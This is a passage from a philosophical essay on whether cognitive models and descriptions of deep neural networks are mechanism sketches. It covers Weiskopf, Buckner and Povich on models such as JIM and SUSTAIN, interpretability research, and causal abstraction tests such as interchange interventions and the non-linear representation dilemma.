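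The philosopher Stuart Glennan thinks that such models are already mechanistic, because they describe parts and how those parts affect one another. Weiskopf objects that the parts of a mechanism need an arrangement in space. A heart cannot beat unless its valves and ventricles are in the right positions. He argues that if a part can be a process spread across the cortex, it becomes hard to tell where a mechanism ends or what calling something a mechanism rules out.

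Weiskopf argues that models face plenty of constraints even if they need not match the brain's anatomy. He is replying to the objection that any model would then do, given a strange enough way of mapping it onto the brain. ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, for example, differ on whether people store only individual examples, and psychologists have tested this mostly with behavioural experiments. A model of classification also has to be consistent with well-supported models of memory and attention. These constraints answer the objection, but they do not remove Piccinini and Craver's worry that two models with different internal workings can predict the same behaviour.

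### The autonomy of cognitive models

In a later chapter, *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf generalizes the argument, claiming that psychology can divide up the mind in its own way, with only loose constraints from neuroscience (taxonomic autonomy), and that a cognitive model can be enough by itself to explain a psychological phenomenon (explanatory autonomy). Neither kind of autonomy implies that psychologists should ignore the brain, since evidence for a cognitive model can come from anywhere, including brain scans.

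The chapter emphasizes space more than the earlier paper did. The length of an arrow in a box-and-arrow diagram of memory means nothing, unlike the width of the gap in a diagram of the junction between two nerve cells. Weiskopf compares cognitive models to models of an economy, in which a central bank affects commercial banks by setting their borrowing rate. Economists can explain this effect without considering where the banks are.

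He also distinguishes two ways of improving a model. Intralevel elaboration adds detail about the components already in the model, while interlevel elaboration explains how each component works by describing its parts. He argues that psychologists can do intralevel elaboration in their own vocabulary, so their models need not remain sketches. And if a complete explanation required interlevel elaboration, neuroscientific explanations would be incomplete too, because the parts of neurons have parts of their own.

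Weiskopf argues that a functional component can be real even if its location is unknown. His example is the phonological loop, the part of Alan Baddeley's model of short-term memory that holds words by their sound. People find a list such as "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to remember than a list of words that sound different, whereas similarity of meaning makes no difference. The effect disappears if they have to keep repeating a word while reading the list, which suggests that they normally turn written words into sounds by silently saying them. Speech in an unfamiliar language also disrupts their memory for written digits, but white noise does not. Experimenters can therefore activate, alter and block the loop with predictable results. He calls such a component a control variable, by analogy with a dial or lever.

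Povich replies that the chapter confuses two kinds of level. Finding out which neural structure acts as the phonological loop adds detail at the same level, because it does not explain how that structure works. A model with that detail can be used to answer more questions about what would happen if something changed. Povich also suggests that mechanists could stop insisting on the word "sketch". A functional analysis might be a complete description of a mechanism in abstract terms, even if it does not look like a diagram of a machine, provided that its concepts pick out features of the mechanism.

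Piccinini made a similar point in the comments on Weiskopf's blog post *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, arguing that models of mechanisms can also leave out spatial relations. Another commenter, Dan Ryder, noticed that both sides accept robust detectability as a sign that a component is real, and wondered whether the dispute was partly about terminology. It may well be for the phonological loop, since both sides can agree that the loop is real and probably distributed, and differ only over whether to call it part of a mechanism. Fast enabling links are different, because no broader definition of "part" would include a connection that cannot exist.

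### Buckner's objections

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2015 that the three techniques either make an explanation worse or leave it as a mechanism sketch. Beck and Grayot (2021), in *New functionalism and the social and behavioral sciences*, present his argument before defending Weiskopf against it.

Buckner holds that fictionalization helps a model explain one aspect of a phenomenon by sacrificing its ability to explain another. For example, JIM cannot be used to predict how a person's object recognition would change if signals between distant brain regions slowed down, because its links have no delay. More generally, predictions about how changes would affect the system are likely to be false if they rely on a fictional component.

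Buckner distinguishes two forms of reification, one of which is fissional reification, where a model has two components but the system has one. His objection, which he calls the "A without B" challenge, is that if a system cannot do A without using the mechanism that does B, a model that separates them will be worse at answering questions about whether the system can do A without B than an otherwise identical model that does not. For example, if the same neural activity both stores and processes a symbol, a model with separate components would wrongly imply that an injury could destroy the processing and leave the stored symbol intact.

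Fusional reification treats several things as one. Just and Carpenter's supply of activation fits this description. Their model would represent both a loss of connections and a shortage of neurotransmitter as a smaller supply, even if the two had different effects on comprehension. If lumping things together hides no such difference, Buckner regards it as just another form of abstraction.

He accepts functional abstraction, but only as a way of making a sketch. Once modellers have removed the fictions and reifications, he sees little reason to think that the remaining components of cognitive models are in principle impossible to localize. A useful abstraction should therefore eventually lead to a fuller description of the mechanism.

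The objection to fictions and reifications depends on comparing a model with a better one. JIM would explain more if an accurate account of synchrony replaced its links, but Hummel and Biederman had no such account, and a model can explain one thing while being wrong about another. Buckner's argument is a good reason to replace the links when possible, but a weaker reason to say that JIM explains nothing until then.

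Beck and Grayot hold that a model's purpose determines whether a lost detail matters. Two firms can have the same demand for copper even if they make decisions in very different ways. An economist explaining what the firms have in common gains nothing from a description of how one of them decides. Beck and Grayot make this case for the social and behavioural sciences, and leave open how far it extends to cognitive science. *A Defence of Functional Kinds* argues that Buckner overlooks multiple realisation, since a functional model may answer questions about what would happen if one structure replaced another.

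In the comments on *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, Weiskopf said that modellers decide what their models are meant to apply to. Buckner objected that modellers rarely know enough to rule out facts about space and structure in advance, and that any modeller could escape criticism by declaring the awkward facts irrelevant.

His example was a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Dare Baldwin on how children learn words. An experimenter put two new toys in separate buckets, looked into one bucket and said "modi". When the children later had to find the modi, they usually chose the toy from that bucket, and psychologists concluded that they had understood which toy the experimenter meant. In 2011 Larissa Samuelson and colleagues tried several variations and found that cues like the experimenter's gaze were neither necessary nor sufficient. The children's choices depended on each toy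 keeping a consistent location. Samuelson's team reproduced the full range of results with a model that used spatially organised maps. Buckner thinks that supporters of the earlier models could not reasonably have dismissed these variations as outside their subject.

This is a good example of modellers being wrong about what was relevant. It is weaker evidence that they need to know how the brain is laid out, because a model can represent where a toy is without representing where its own components are. Buckner granted that a clever functionalist could probably build such a model.

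### Evidence from brain imaging

Povich (2015) argues in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that the same three models are all mechanism sketches. The models' inventors have looked for the components in the brain, and Povich thinks the results support treating the models as incomplete descriptions of the brain.

Povich agrees that fast enabling links are fictional and that JIM cannot run without them, but denies that they explain anything. They stand in for whatever produces binding in the brain, like a black box, and can still help researchers decide what to investigate. Physiologists once used equations for ion flow through cell membranes that wrongly assumed that the ions did not affect one another's rate of flow. The equations' failures gave clues about how the channels work. Similarly, the links give researchers a reason to ask whether neurons can fire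 in step without changing how active their neighbours are.

Hummel and Biederman give this reading some support, since they left open whether researchers would find a counterpart of the links in the brain. But a fast enabling link has definite properties that are impossible, whereas a black box leaves its contents unspecified. Completing JIM would mean replacing the links, and Weiskopf could fairly say that this is more than filling a gap.

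For JIM's geons, Povich relies on a 2006 experiment by Kenneth Hayworth and Irving Biederman. Participants lay in a brain scanner, saw two line drawings in succession, and said whether they showed the same object. The second drawing was always in mirror image. In some trials the two drawings were complements, each containing what the other lacked. Hayworth and Biederman made complements in two ways:

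- They deleted every other line and corner from each part of the object, so that both drawings showed all the parts but had no lines in common.
- They deleted half of the parts, so that the two drawings showed different parts of the same object.

The experiment relied on the assumption that a brain region responds less strongly when two successive pictures activate it in the same way. In the lateral occipital complex, a region involved in recognising objects, the response fell when the drawings shared their parts but not their lines, and did not fall when they showed different parts. This suggests that the region represents parts, as JIM's middle layers do, rather than particular lines or whole objects. The result is evidence for that one idea in JIM, but it does not show that the brain goes through the model's seven stages, and another model that built objects out of parts could also predict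 it.

The evidence about ALCOVE and SUSTAIN comes from model-based functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity after a short delay. In the model-based version, researchers run a cognitive model on the same trials as the participants and record how one of its internal quantities changes from trial to trial. They adjust this record for the delay and look for brain regions whose signal follows it. This lets them compare models that fit people's behaviour equally well.

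Tyler Davis, Bradley Love and Alison Preston published such a study in 2012. Participants learned to sort eight drawings of beetles by whether they lived in hole A or hole B, and found out after each answer whether it was right. A simple rule, such as "beetles with thick legs live in hole A", worked for six of the beetles. The other two were exceptions, whose legs matched those of the beetles in the opposite hole.

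Both models predict that errors are larger for the exceptions and shrink as people learn. Their predictions differ for recognition strength, which is how familiar a beetle should seem. ALCOVE stores every beetle separately, so it predicts no advantage for the exceptions. SUSTAIN can group the beetles that follow the rule and store the exceptions apart, and predicts that the exceptions are easier to recognise.

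Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, tracked both of SUSTAIN's measures. It tracked ALCOVE's measure of error but not its measure of recognition strength. Povich concludes that SUSTAIN is better supported as a description of the actual mechanism, and that imaging can find even widely distributed components. On this view, the difficulty of locating such components, which Weiskopf complains about, is a practical one that better methods can reduce. Allowing distributed components also would not make everything a mechanism. A fluid, for instance, is a mere aggregate with respect to its concentration, because concentration does not depend on how the particles are arranged.

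The study undermines the idea that neural evidence is of little help in choosing between cognitive models. Weiskopf can accept that, since he allows evidence from any source. It is less clear whether the study shows that SUSTAIN's components are parts of the brain. Povich counts a significant correlation between the model's predictions and the brain's signal as correspondence. Craver's test for a component is stricter, because researchers must manipulate the part as well as the whole. Davis and colleagues varied the task and recorded the brain's response, but they did not alter activity in the medial temporal lobe to see whether people sorted the beetles differently. The two quantities they tracked also summarise how the whole model responds to a beetle, so a region's activity could track both even if the region contained nothing like separate clusters or attentional gates.

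## What changes when the system explained is a deep neural network

A deep network can enter this debate as a model of the brain, like JIM or ALCOVE, or as the system to be explained. In the first case, the question is whether the network is a sketch of the mechanism by which people see. In the second, the question is whether a description of the network, such as "it abstracts from pose and lighting", is a sketch of the network's own mechanism. The literature often treats these as one question, but the answers can differ. Researchers could fully describe the mechanism of a network that works nothing like the visual system, and they could also build a good model of the brain without understanding how the model works.

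### Networks as sketches of the brain

Buckner asks how anything can learn a general category from particular examples, and proposes that networks and mammals do it in the same way, which he calls transformational abstraction. Chairs, for example, are hard to recognise because pictures of them differ in size, position, rotation and other ways that don't change what the picture shows. Vision researchers call these nuisance variables. Transformational abstraction turns a picture into a long series of representations, each less sensitive to nuisance variables than the last, until the representations of cats are closer to one another than to those of dogs.

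A convolutional network produces this effect by alternating convolution and max-pooling. In convolution, each small set of weights, or filter, maps where one feature appears. Max-pooling then passes on only the largest activation from a few neighbouring patches. Suppose a filter for vertical edges gives 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on four neighbouring patches, so max-pooling passes on 0.9. If the chair moves slightly and the activations become 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the next layer still receives 0.9, the same number for both photographs. Later layers repeat both operations for angles built from lines and shapes built from angles.

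This account gives the word "abstracts" some content by naming two kinds of unit and an activity for each. It does not specify which filters a particular network has learned, or which of them matter for recognizing chairs.

The comparison with the brain goes back to 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge at one position and orientation, while complex cells responded to the same edge over a range of positions. They supposed that each complex cell received input from several simple cells. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with this structure, and modern convolutional networks share its basic design. If Hubel and Wiesel's account were right, filter units would correspond to simple cells and pooling units to complex cells, and the network would describe the brain's mechanism fairly literally.

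Buckner gives two reasons to doubt this. First, later work confirmed that the cells fall into two groups by how they fire, but found no such division in their wiring. The two firing patterns seem to come from an interaction between the wiring and the cells' firing thresholds, so the network copies the part of Hubel and Wiesel's account that turned out to be wrong. Second, networks make mistakes that people do not. Adding noise that a person barely notices to a photograph can make a network confidently mislabel it. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, often fool other networks with different designs and training.

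To keep the network as an explanation of the brain, Buckner narrows what it has to explain. It should explain how mammals in general tell categories apart in natural scenes, but need not predict every judgement a person would make about every possible picture. One could then call the network a mechanism sketch, with the wiring of simple and complex cells as a black box. Buckner prefers to say that it describes a "generic mechanism", an idea he takes from Catherine Stinson. A generic mechanism is a kind of organisation that many systems share, and a model can describe it without matching any one system in detail. Here, the shared organisation alternates linear operations, which detect features, with nonlinear ones, which provide tolerance.

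The generic mechanism is the better option. Calling the wiring a black box has the same problem as it did with JIM's fast enabling links, since the network's wiring is definite and wrong as a description of the cortex. A generic mechanism avoids this problem because it attributes to the brain only the features it shares with the network, but many other systems share those features too. Buckner accepts that another of these systems may fit people better, and cites a study in which networks predicted people's judgements of individual images less well than rhesus monkeys did. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) also points out that roughly ten times as much information flows backwards through the visual cortex as forwards, while a standard convolutional network has no backward flow when it labels a picture.

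Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, set a more exact standard for when a network describes the brain's mechanism. They start from David Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to components of the mechanism, and add two more. The model must run, taking the kind of input the animal gets and producing the behaviour on new examples. It should also match an animal's brain in the same way that the brains of two animals of one species match each other.

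The second addition matters because no two monkeys match neuron for neuron. For the higher visual areas, researchers often assume instead that they can predict the response of a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of neurons in another:

n(x) = a₁n₁(x) + a₂n₂(x) + …

Here x is a picture, n₁, n₂ and so on are the responses of the second monkey's neurons, and a₁, a₂ and so on are constants. Cao and Yamins replace the second monkey with the network, so that a weighted sum of the network's units forms a "synthetic neuron" to compare with a real one. In published experiments, late layers of a network predicted about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the object-recognition pathway. One monkey's neurons do not perfectly predict another's either, and Cao and Yamins estimate that allowing for this raises the figure to about 87%.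 Intermediate layers best predicted responses in an intermediate area, and early layers best predicted those in the early areas.

Cao and Yamins reject two accurate kinds of network as mechanistic models. One is a seven-layer network trained to reproduce the inputs and outputs of a single neuron. It did so very well, but its layers correspond to nothing inside the cell. The other is a network with one enormous layer, which could in principle approximate anything a deep network does but would lack the brain's sequence of stages. Cao and Yamins's positive evidence has the same limit as the brain-imaging study of SUSTAIN, because nobody altered the brain to see what would follow. They also note that no experiment has yet collected enough data to confirm that weighted sums are the right way to match two animals.

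### Leaving out the hardware

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that functional analyses of networks are mechanism sketches because they omit the hardware. Designers specify a network as a mathematical object. The specification determines which numbers to multiply, but not which transistors multiply them or how voltages represent them. A strict mechanist would want these details, but Rabiza thinks researchers can usually leave them out, except where the hardware affects performance, as when someone tries to run a large language model on a phone.

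But if an engineer supplied a full wiring diagram of the processor, the sketch would be complete in Rabiza's sense, and we would still not know what "abstracts from pose" refers to. Conversely, someone could find out exactly which units respond to chair legs, and how the label depends on them, without knowing whether the calculation was done on a graphics card or on paper. By Boone and Piccinini's standard, the missing hardware is hardly a gap, since it doesn't affect the labels as long as the machine does the arithmetic correctly.

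The gaps that matter for the chair network are inside it. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many interpretability studies find a component that affects the behaviour without saying what operation it performs, or map a circuit without breaking it into steps. For example, researchers had located factual information in a language model's middle layers, so changing those layers seemed a good way to edit a fact. A later study found that knowing the location did not make the editing effective. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misdescribed what the layers do because nobody had set out, step by step, how the model produced its answer. "Store", in the claim that the layers store the fact, is a filler term in Craver's sense, and a diagram of the processor would not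 help to replace it.

### A complete description that explains little

Interpretability researchers can read every weight, so they have no such gaps in what they can observe. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also perform any experiment on a network and observe all of its effects. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

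Researchers can always write down everything the network does with a photograph, one multiplication and addition after another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they add that it is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If a photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and the first layer applies 64 filters to the 3-by-3 patch around each pixel, the trace of that layer alone contains about 87 million multiplications. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about writing out a whole language model as one giant function. The formula would be correct but useless for explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular situation.

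The trace is awkward for both sides of the debate. It lists every unit, what each one does, and in what order, with no gaps or filler terms. If filling gaps were enough to improve an explanation, the trace would be the best possible explanation of why the network labeled a photograph "chair". Craver did say that an ideally complete model would be too unwieldy to enlighten anybody. Biologists are far from having such a model, but researchers studying a network start with something very close to one. They still have to select the details that make a difference, as Boone and Piccinini ask.

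Weiskopf's standard is that researchers can use an explanatory model to work out what would happen if things were different. This has a similar problem, because a full list of the network's weights meets it perfectly. A researcher can delete a unit, run the program and see what the network does without it, yet understand the network no better. So the standard needs a further condition, perhaps that a person can get the answer from the model without running the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that explanations compress what they explain by finding regularities that cover many cases. They add that compression is not sufficient, since zipping a file does not obviously help anyone understand it.

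Every unit and weight in a network is already known, but a sketch of the network can still omit which units work together, what they compute jointly, and which of the remaining numbers are irrelevant. The trace determines these facts without stating them. For example, three hundred activations might together register a chair leg wherever it appears in the picture, but no line of the trace would show this.

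Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit both to explain what they observe. The comparison is right about the method but less apt about what is posited, since a new particle adds to the things physicists already knew about, while a feature groups numbers that researchers already have. A mistaken grouping consists of the same numbers as a correct one, so finding the numbers in the network does not confirm that the feature is there.

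There may also be no short description to find. Cao and Yamins suspect that brains do not produce their behaviour through simple algorithms whose variables make psychological sense, and that some of the concise descriptions researchers hope for do not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the opposite conjecture about networks, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true. If it were false for chair recognition, "abstracts" would be a filler term, and nothing much shorter than the full calculation could replace it. Piccinini and Craver could still call the explanation a sketch, but completing it would make it less useful.

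### Whether a network has parts

Researchers who look for mechanisms often use two strategies that the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described. Decomposition divides a capacity into simpler functions, and localization assigns each function to a part of the system. Kästner and Crook recommend both for networks. But Weiskopf, following Bechtel and Richardson, argues that decomposition can succeed where localization fails, because the simpler functions may not correspond to separate parts. Vilas and colleagues similarly report that large projects to map the brain's connections disappointed people who had expected the maps to reveal how cognition works, partly because neural parts rarely match functions one to one.

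The obvious parts of a network are its units. Rabiza reports that the philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of a program's components is enough when they are as "tiny, simple, and numerous" as the units of a deep network. The trace has the same problem. This objection doesn't show that units aren't parts, and the interesting question is whether a network also has larger ones.

Duede considers the view that only a deep neural network as a whole represents anything, because every unit helps to represent every content. Changing one weight anywhere would then change the representation everywhere. Duede compares this to the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. Changing the signal at one moment changes the strengths of waves across the whole sum. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a direction that represents chair legs. Duede does not show that networks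 are like this, but argues that nothing rules it out and that it would explain why specific contents are hard to find inside them.

Duede also objects to Buckner's picture of shapes built from angles and angles from lines. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, but that does not mean its concepts are made of the earlier layer's concepts. Duede says that a photograph of a painting of an orchard preserves much of the information in the painting, but represents the painting rather than the orchard.

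Taken literally, the claim that every change spreads everywhere is too strong for these networks. Changing a weight in the last layer leaves every earlier activation as it was, and if a unit's activation is zero for a given photograph, changing a weight on its output doesn't affect the network's output for that photograph. Researchers can measure how far other changes spread, and in some cases they have found fairly specific units. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, which classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain. Such units would be surprising if every unit contributed equally to every content.

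Duede's point about the role of chance is stronger. If someone trains the same network again, its units will usually end up with different roles, so nothing about a given unit seems to make it the one that responds to chair legs. But neurons differ in the same way from one monkey to the next, and few people conclude from this that monkeys' brains have no working parts.

Most defenders of mechanistic interpretability answer Creel's doubt by looking for parts above the level of single units, and they would answer the global view the same way. Kästner and Crook count as a part any robust pattern that sustains the system's behaviour, including circuits, such as one that detects curves in an image network, and regions of activation space. These patterns form during training and are not designed by anyone. Rabiza likewise thinks circuits and patterns of activation are better candidates than single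 units. Biologists already accept such parts. Physiologists, as Cao and Yamins mention, treat the flow of ions into a cell as one thing, although it consists of a great many ions with no fixed place in it. Cao and Yamins's own synthetic neuron is a weighted sum of units, and measuring how far a layer's activations point in a given direction means computing such a sum.

### What still fails to count as a part

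If directions are parts, the word "part" needs limits. Even a layer with two units has infinitely many directions. A researcher could read off the first activation, the second, their sum, their difference, or twice the first plus three times the second. If all of these were parts, researchers could easily find a part for almost any named function.

One way to narrow down the candidate directions is to require that the network use them. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property off a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a stricter test with three conditions from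 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must do worse at its task when researchers remove that information, and researchers must be able to cause errors by adding the information to the activations for an input that lacks the property. A direction for chair legs would meet the last condition if adding it to the activations for a photograph of a cushion made the label "chair" more likely.

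These conditions are close to Craver's test for a component, and they exclude a great deal. They still don't pick out a single direction. Suppose the network really does use one direction for legs, and researchers remove a different one at an angle θ to it. If the activations pointed entirely along the leg direction before, the fraction of their strength that remains along it is

1 − cos²θ

At 45 degrees this is one half. The network may well miss some chairs as a result, and the researchers may conclude they have found the part responsible. To guard against this, they would have to compare neighbouring directions and show that one has a larger or more specific effect than the rest.

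Directions are also less independent of one another than ordinary parts. Millière and Buckner, following a standard account of causation, say that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. A surgeon can replace a heart valve and leave the ventricle alone. In a layer of n units, at most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, but Rabiza describes a 512-unit layer in which a sparse autoencoder found more than 4,000 features. Some of their directions must overlap, so pushing the activations along one will also change how far they point along others. This may not matter much if the overlaps are small, but it makes the separateness of these directions a matter of degree, unlike that of the valve.

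Weiskopf, who requires the parts of a mechanism to be arranged in space, would object that a network as such has no spatial arrangement, because its numbers can be stored anywhere in a computer's memory. But its layers do have an order. While a standard image network is labelling a photograph, a unit can affect only later layers, and only through its connections. If the feature for chairs appeared only in a later layer than the feature for legs, it would be false to say that the network first recognises the chair and then uses this to find the legs. Connections can therefore limit which explanations are true, in some of the ways that spatial arrangement does for a heart.

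The more serious worry is that a loose notion of parts lets in explanations that seemed to be clear cases of reification. One example is the explanation that the chair network stores a viewpoint-free chair shape and compares every photograph with it. The last layer's score for "chair" is a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The weights are the same for every photograph, and the score is high when the pattern of activations is similar to the pattern of weights. If distributed patterns can be parts, the network does contain a stored item with which it compares every photograph, but it need not contain a shape. A shape has a top and a bottom and can be turned around, and a list of weights doesn't guarantee that anything in the network corresponds to those properties.

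## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a named entity is in the network

Suppose someone claims that the chair network works out the camera angle, turns a stored shape to that angle, and compares it with the photograph. If so, the network must hold a value for the angle while it processes each photograph. Replacing that value with the one from another photograph should change the later steps as the explanation predicts.

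Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test. Researchers write the explanation as a small algorithm and propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable. They then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. The explanation "abstracts from pose and lighting" can't be tested this way as it stands, because it doesn't specify a variable. Researchers would first have to propose one, such as the angle, and say how the label depends on it.

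### The condition

An algorithm in this sense is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. A network has the same form, with activations as its variables. The dispute is about the algorithm's inner variables, which come between its inputs and output.

Comparing the two requires a map, τ, that takes a state of the network and gives the values of the algorithm's variables. It also requires a rule, ω, that pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

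τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here Nᵢ is the network under intervention i, A_ω(i) is the algorithm under the matching intervention, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. Intervening on the network and then applying the map must give the same result as mapping the intervention and then running the algorithm.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping set of one or more units. For example, Geiger and colleagues build a small network in which two units stand for the variable "the first two inputs are equal". One unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive, and the other outputs x₂ − x₁ if that is positive, so the two activations are equal exactly when the two inputs are equal.

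In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which are a form of patching. They run the network on one input, the base, but take the activations at the proposed place from another input, the source. They do the same with the variable in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried)

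When a swap makes no difference to the answer, a network can score well just by giving the same output as before. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of the test to language, therefore concentrated on pairs of inputs for which the swap changes the output. Few trained networks reach an IIA of 1, and Millière and Buckner describe interpretability work on large language models as aiming for approximate abstraction.

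### Two networks that add three numbers

Two tiny networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. Someone explains both by the algorithm "add a and b, then add c", whose only inner variable is S = a + b. Network 1 has the hidden values (a + b, c), and network 2 has (a, b + c). Each adds its two hidden values to get the output, so both give the right sum for every input.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so swapping S should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The networks give these outputs:

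| What the researcher takes from the source | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden value | 12 | 9 |
| Second hidden value | 12 | 15 |
| Both hidden values | 18 | 18 |

Network 1 passes when S is matched with its first hidden value. Swapping its second hidden value also gives 12, but only because c happens to equal a + b in both inputs. If the source is (4, 5, 0) instead, swapping the first value still gives the correct 12, while swapping the second gives 3. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs.

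In network 2, no choice of hidden values gives 12. A more complex map would not help either, because S cannot be computed from a and b + c. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 5) both produce the hidden values (1, 5), but S is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, swapping the first hidden value gives an IIA of 100% for network 1 and 10% for network 2, because network 2 agrees with the algorithm only when b is the same in both inputs.

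The two networks behave identically, but S is a component of only the first. Piccinini and Craver expected that looking inside a system would settle such cases, and here a single interchange intervention does.

But the result depends on which units the researcher may match with S. If S can be matched with the two input units for a and b together, taking both from the source gives the input (4, 5, 3), and both networks output 12. Any network that adds correctly will pass this version of the test, because it only checks the network's output for a new input. To learn anything about the network's internal workings, researchers have to exclude the input units as a match for S and decide which maps to allow.

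### Looking for directions

The strictest choice is to match each variable with whole units. Trained networks often spread information across many units, so this choice would miss much of it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) relaxes this requirement with distributed alignment search. A program rotates the axes of a layer's activation space, replaces the base's coordinates along some of the new axes with the source's, and rotates back. It adjusts the rotation to make as many swaps as possible produce the outcome the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on pairs the program has not used.

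One of the first tasks was hierarchical equality, which psychologists have used to study abstract thought in children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, as opposed to in only one. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on this task, they could not locate the two intermediate results by searching over sets of units, but could after rotating the activation space.

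A mechanist would hope for this kind of result. Psychologists had proposed the algorithm without looking inside any system, and an experiment then found something in the network that its variables could refer to. How strongly the result supports the mechanist depends on how hard the test was to pass, since the program searched for a rotation that would pass it.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

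A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and researchers have found some features that networks seem to represent in other ways. For example, one group found that language models represent the days of the week around a circle. So it is natural to allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

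- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as digital images and finite texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

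To construct the map, the proof first assigns new coordinates to every state a layer can be in, so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. This is possible because the states can be listed, and there are far more real numbers than items on any list. Every coordinate then carries all the information about the input, so any variable of the algorithm can be read from any coordinate.

When a researcher swaps a coordinate, the result is usually a combination that no input produces. The second step of the proof assigns each such combination to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. There are always enough of these activations, because infinitely many unused states lead to each output. The map is therefore constructed so that the network matches the algorithm on every swap a researcher might try.

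No map could find S in Network 2 because that network violates the assumption about information. It gives (1, 2, 3) and (1, 0, 5) the same hidden values. This obstacle to finding a map may be absent in large networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, before training, language models of the usual design almost certainly lose no information, if one ignores numerical rounding.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained maps of increasing complexity. On the hierarchical equality task, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of linear maps fell in the last of three layers, which might suggest that the intermediate results are no longer there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. But the most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

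In a second set of experiments, language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's inner variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with that from a sentence where the giver is named first should change the answer to "Kristi". Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models. Before training, such maps aligned it perfectly with models of every size.

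The most telling experiment concerns networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to decide whether

(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

One algorithm checks the two brackets separately and combines the results. Another checks whether x₃ = x₄ and, separately, whether at least one of the other two pairs matches. Their final answers are always the same, but their inner variables differ. Using a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to hold the second's. With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to hold scored perfectly in that layer, while its rival scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both kinds of network.

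Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network represents in some other way, but if they allow any map, everything passes the test. Sutter and colleagues noticed that the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task, whereas those of the most complex maps were near perfect throughout. They were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps but admitted that they could not give a formal reason.

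### Linear maps can also mislead

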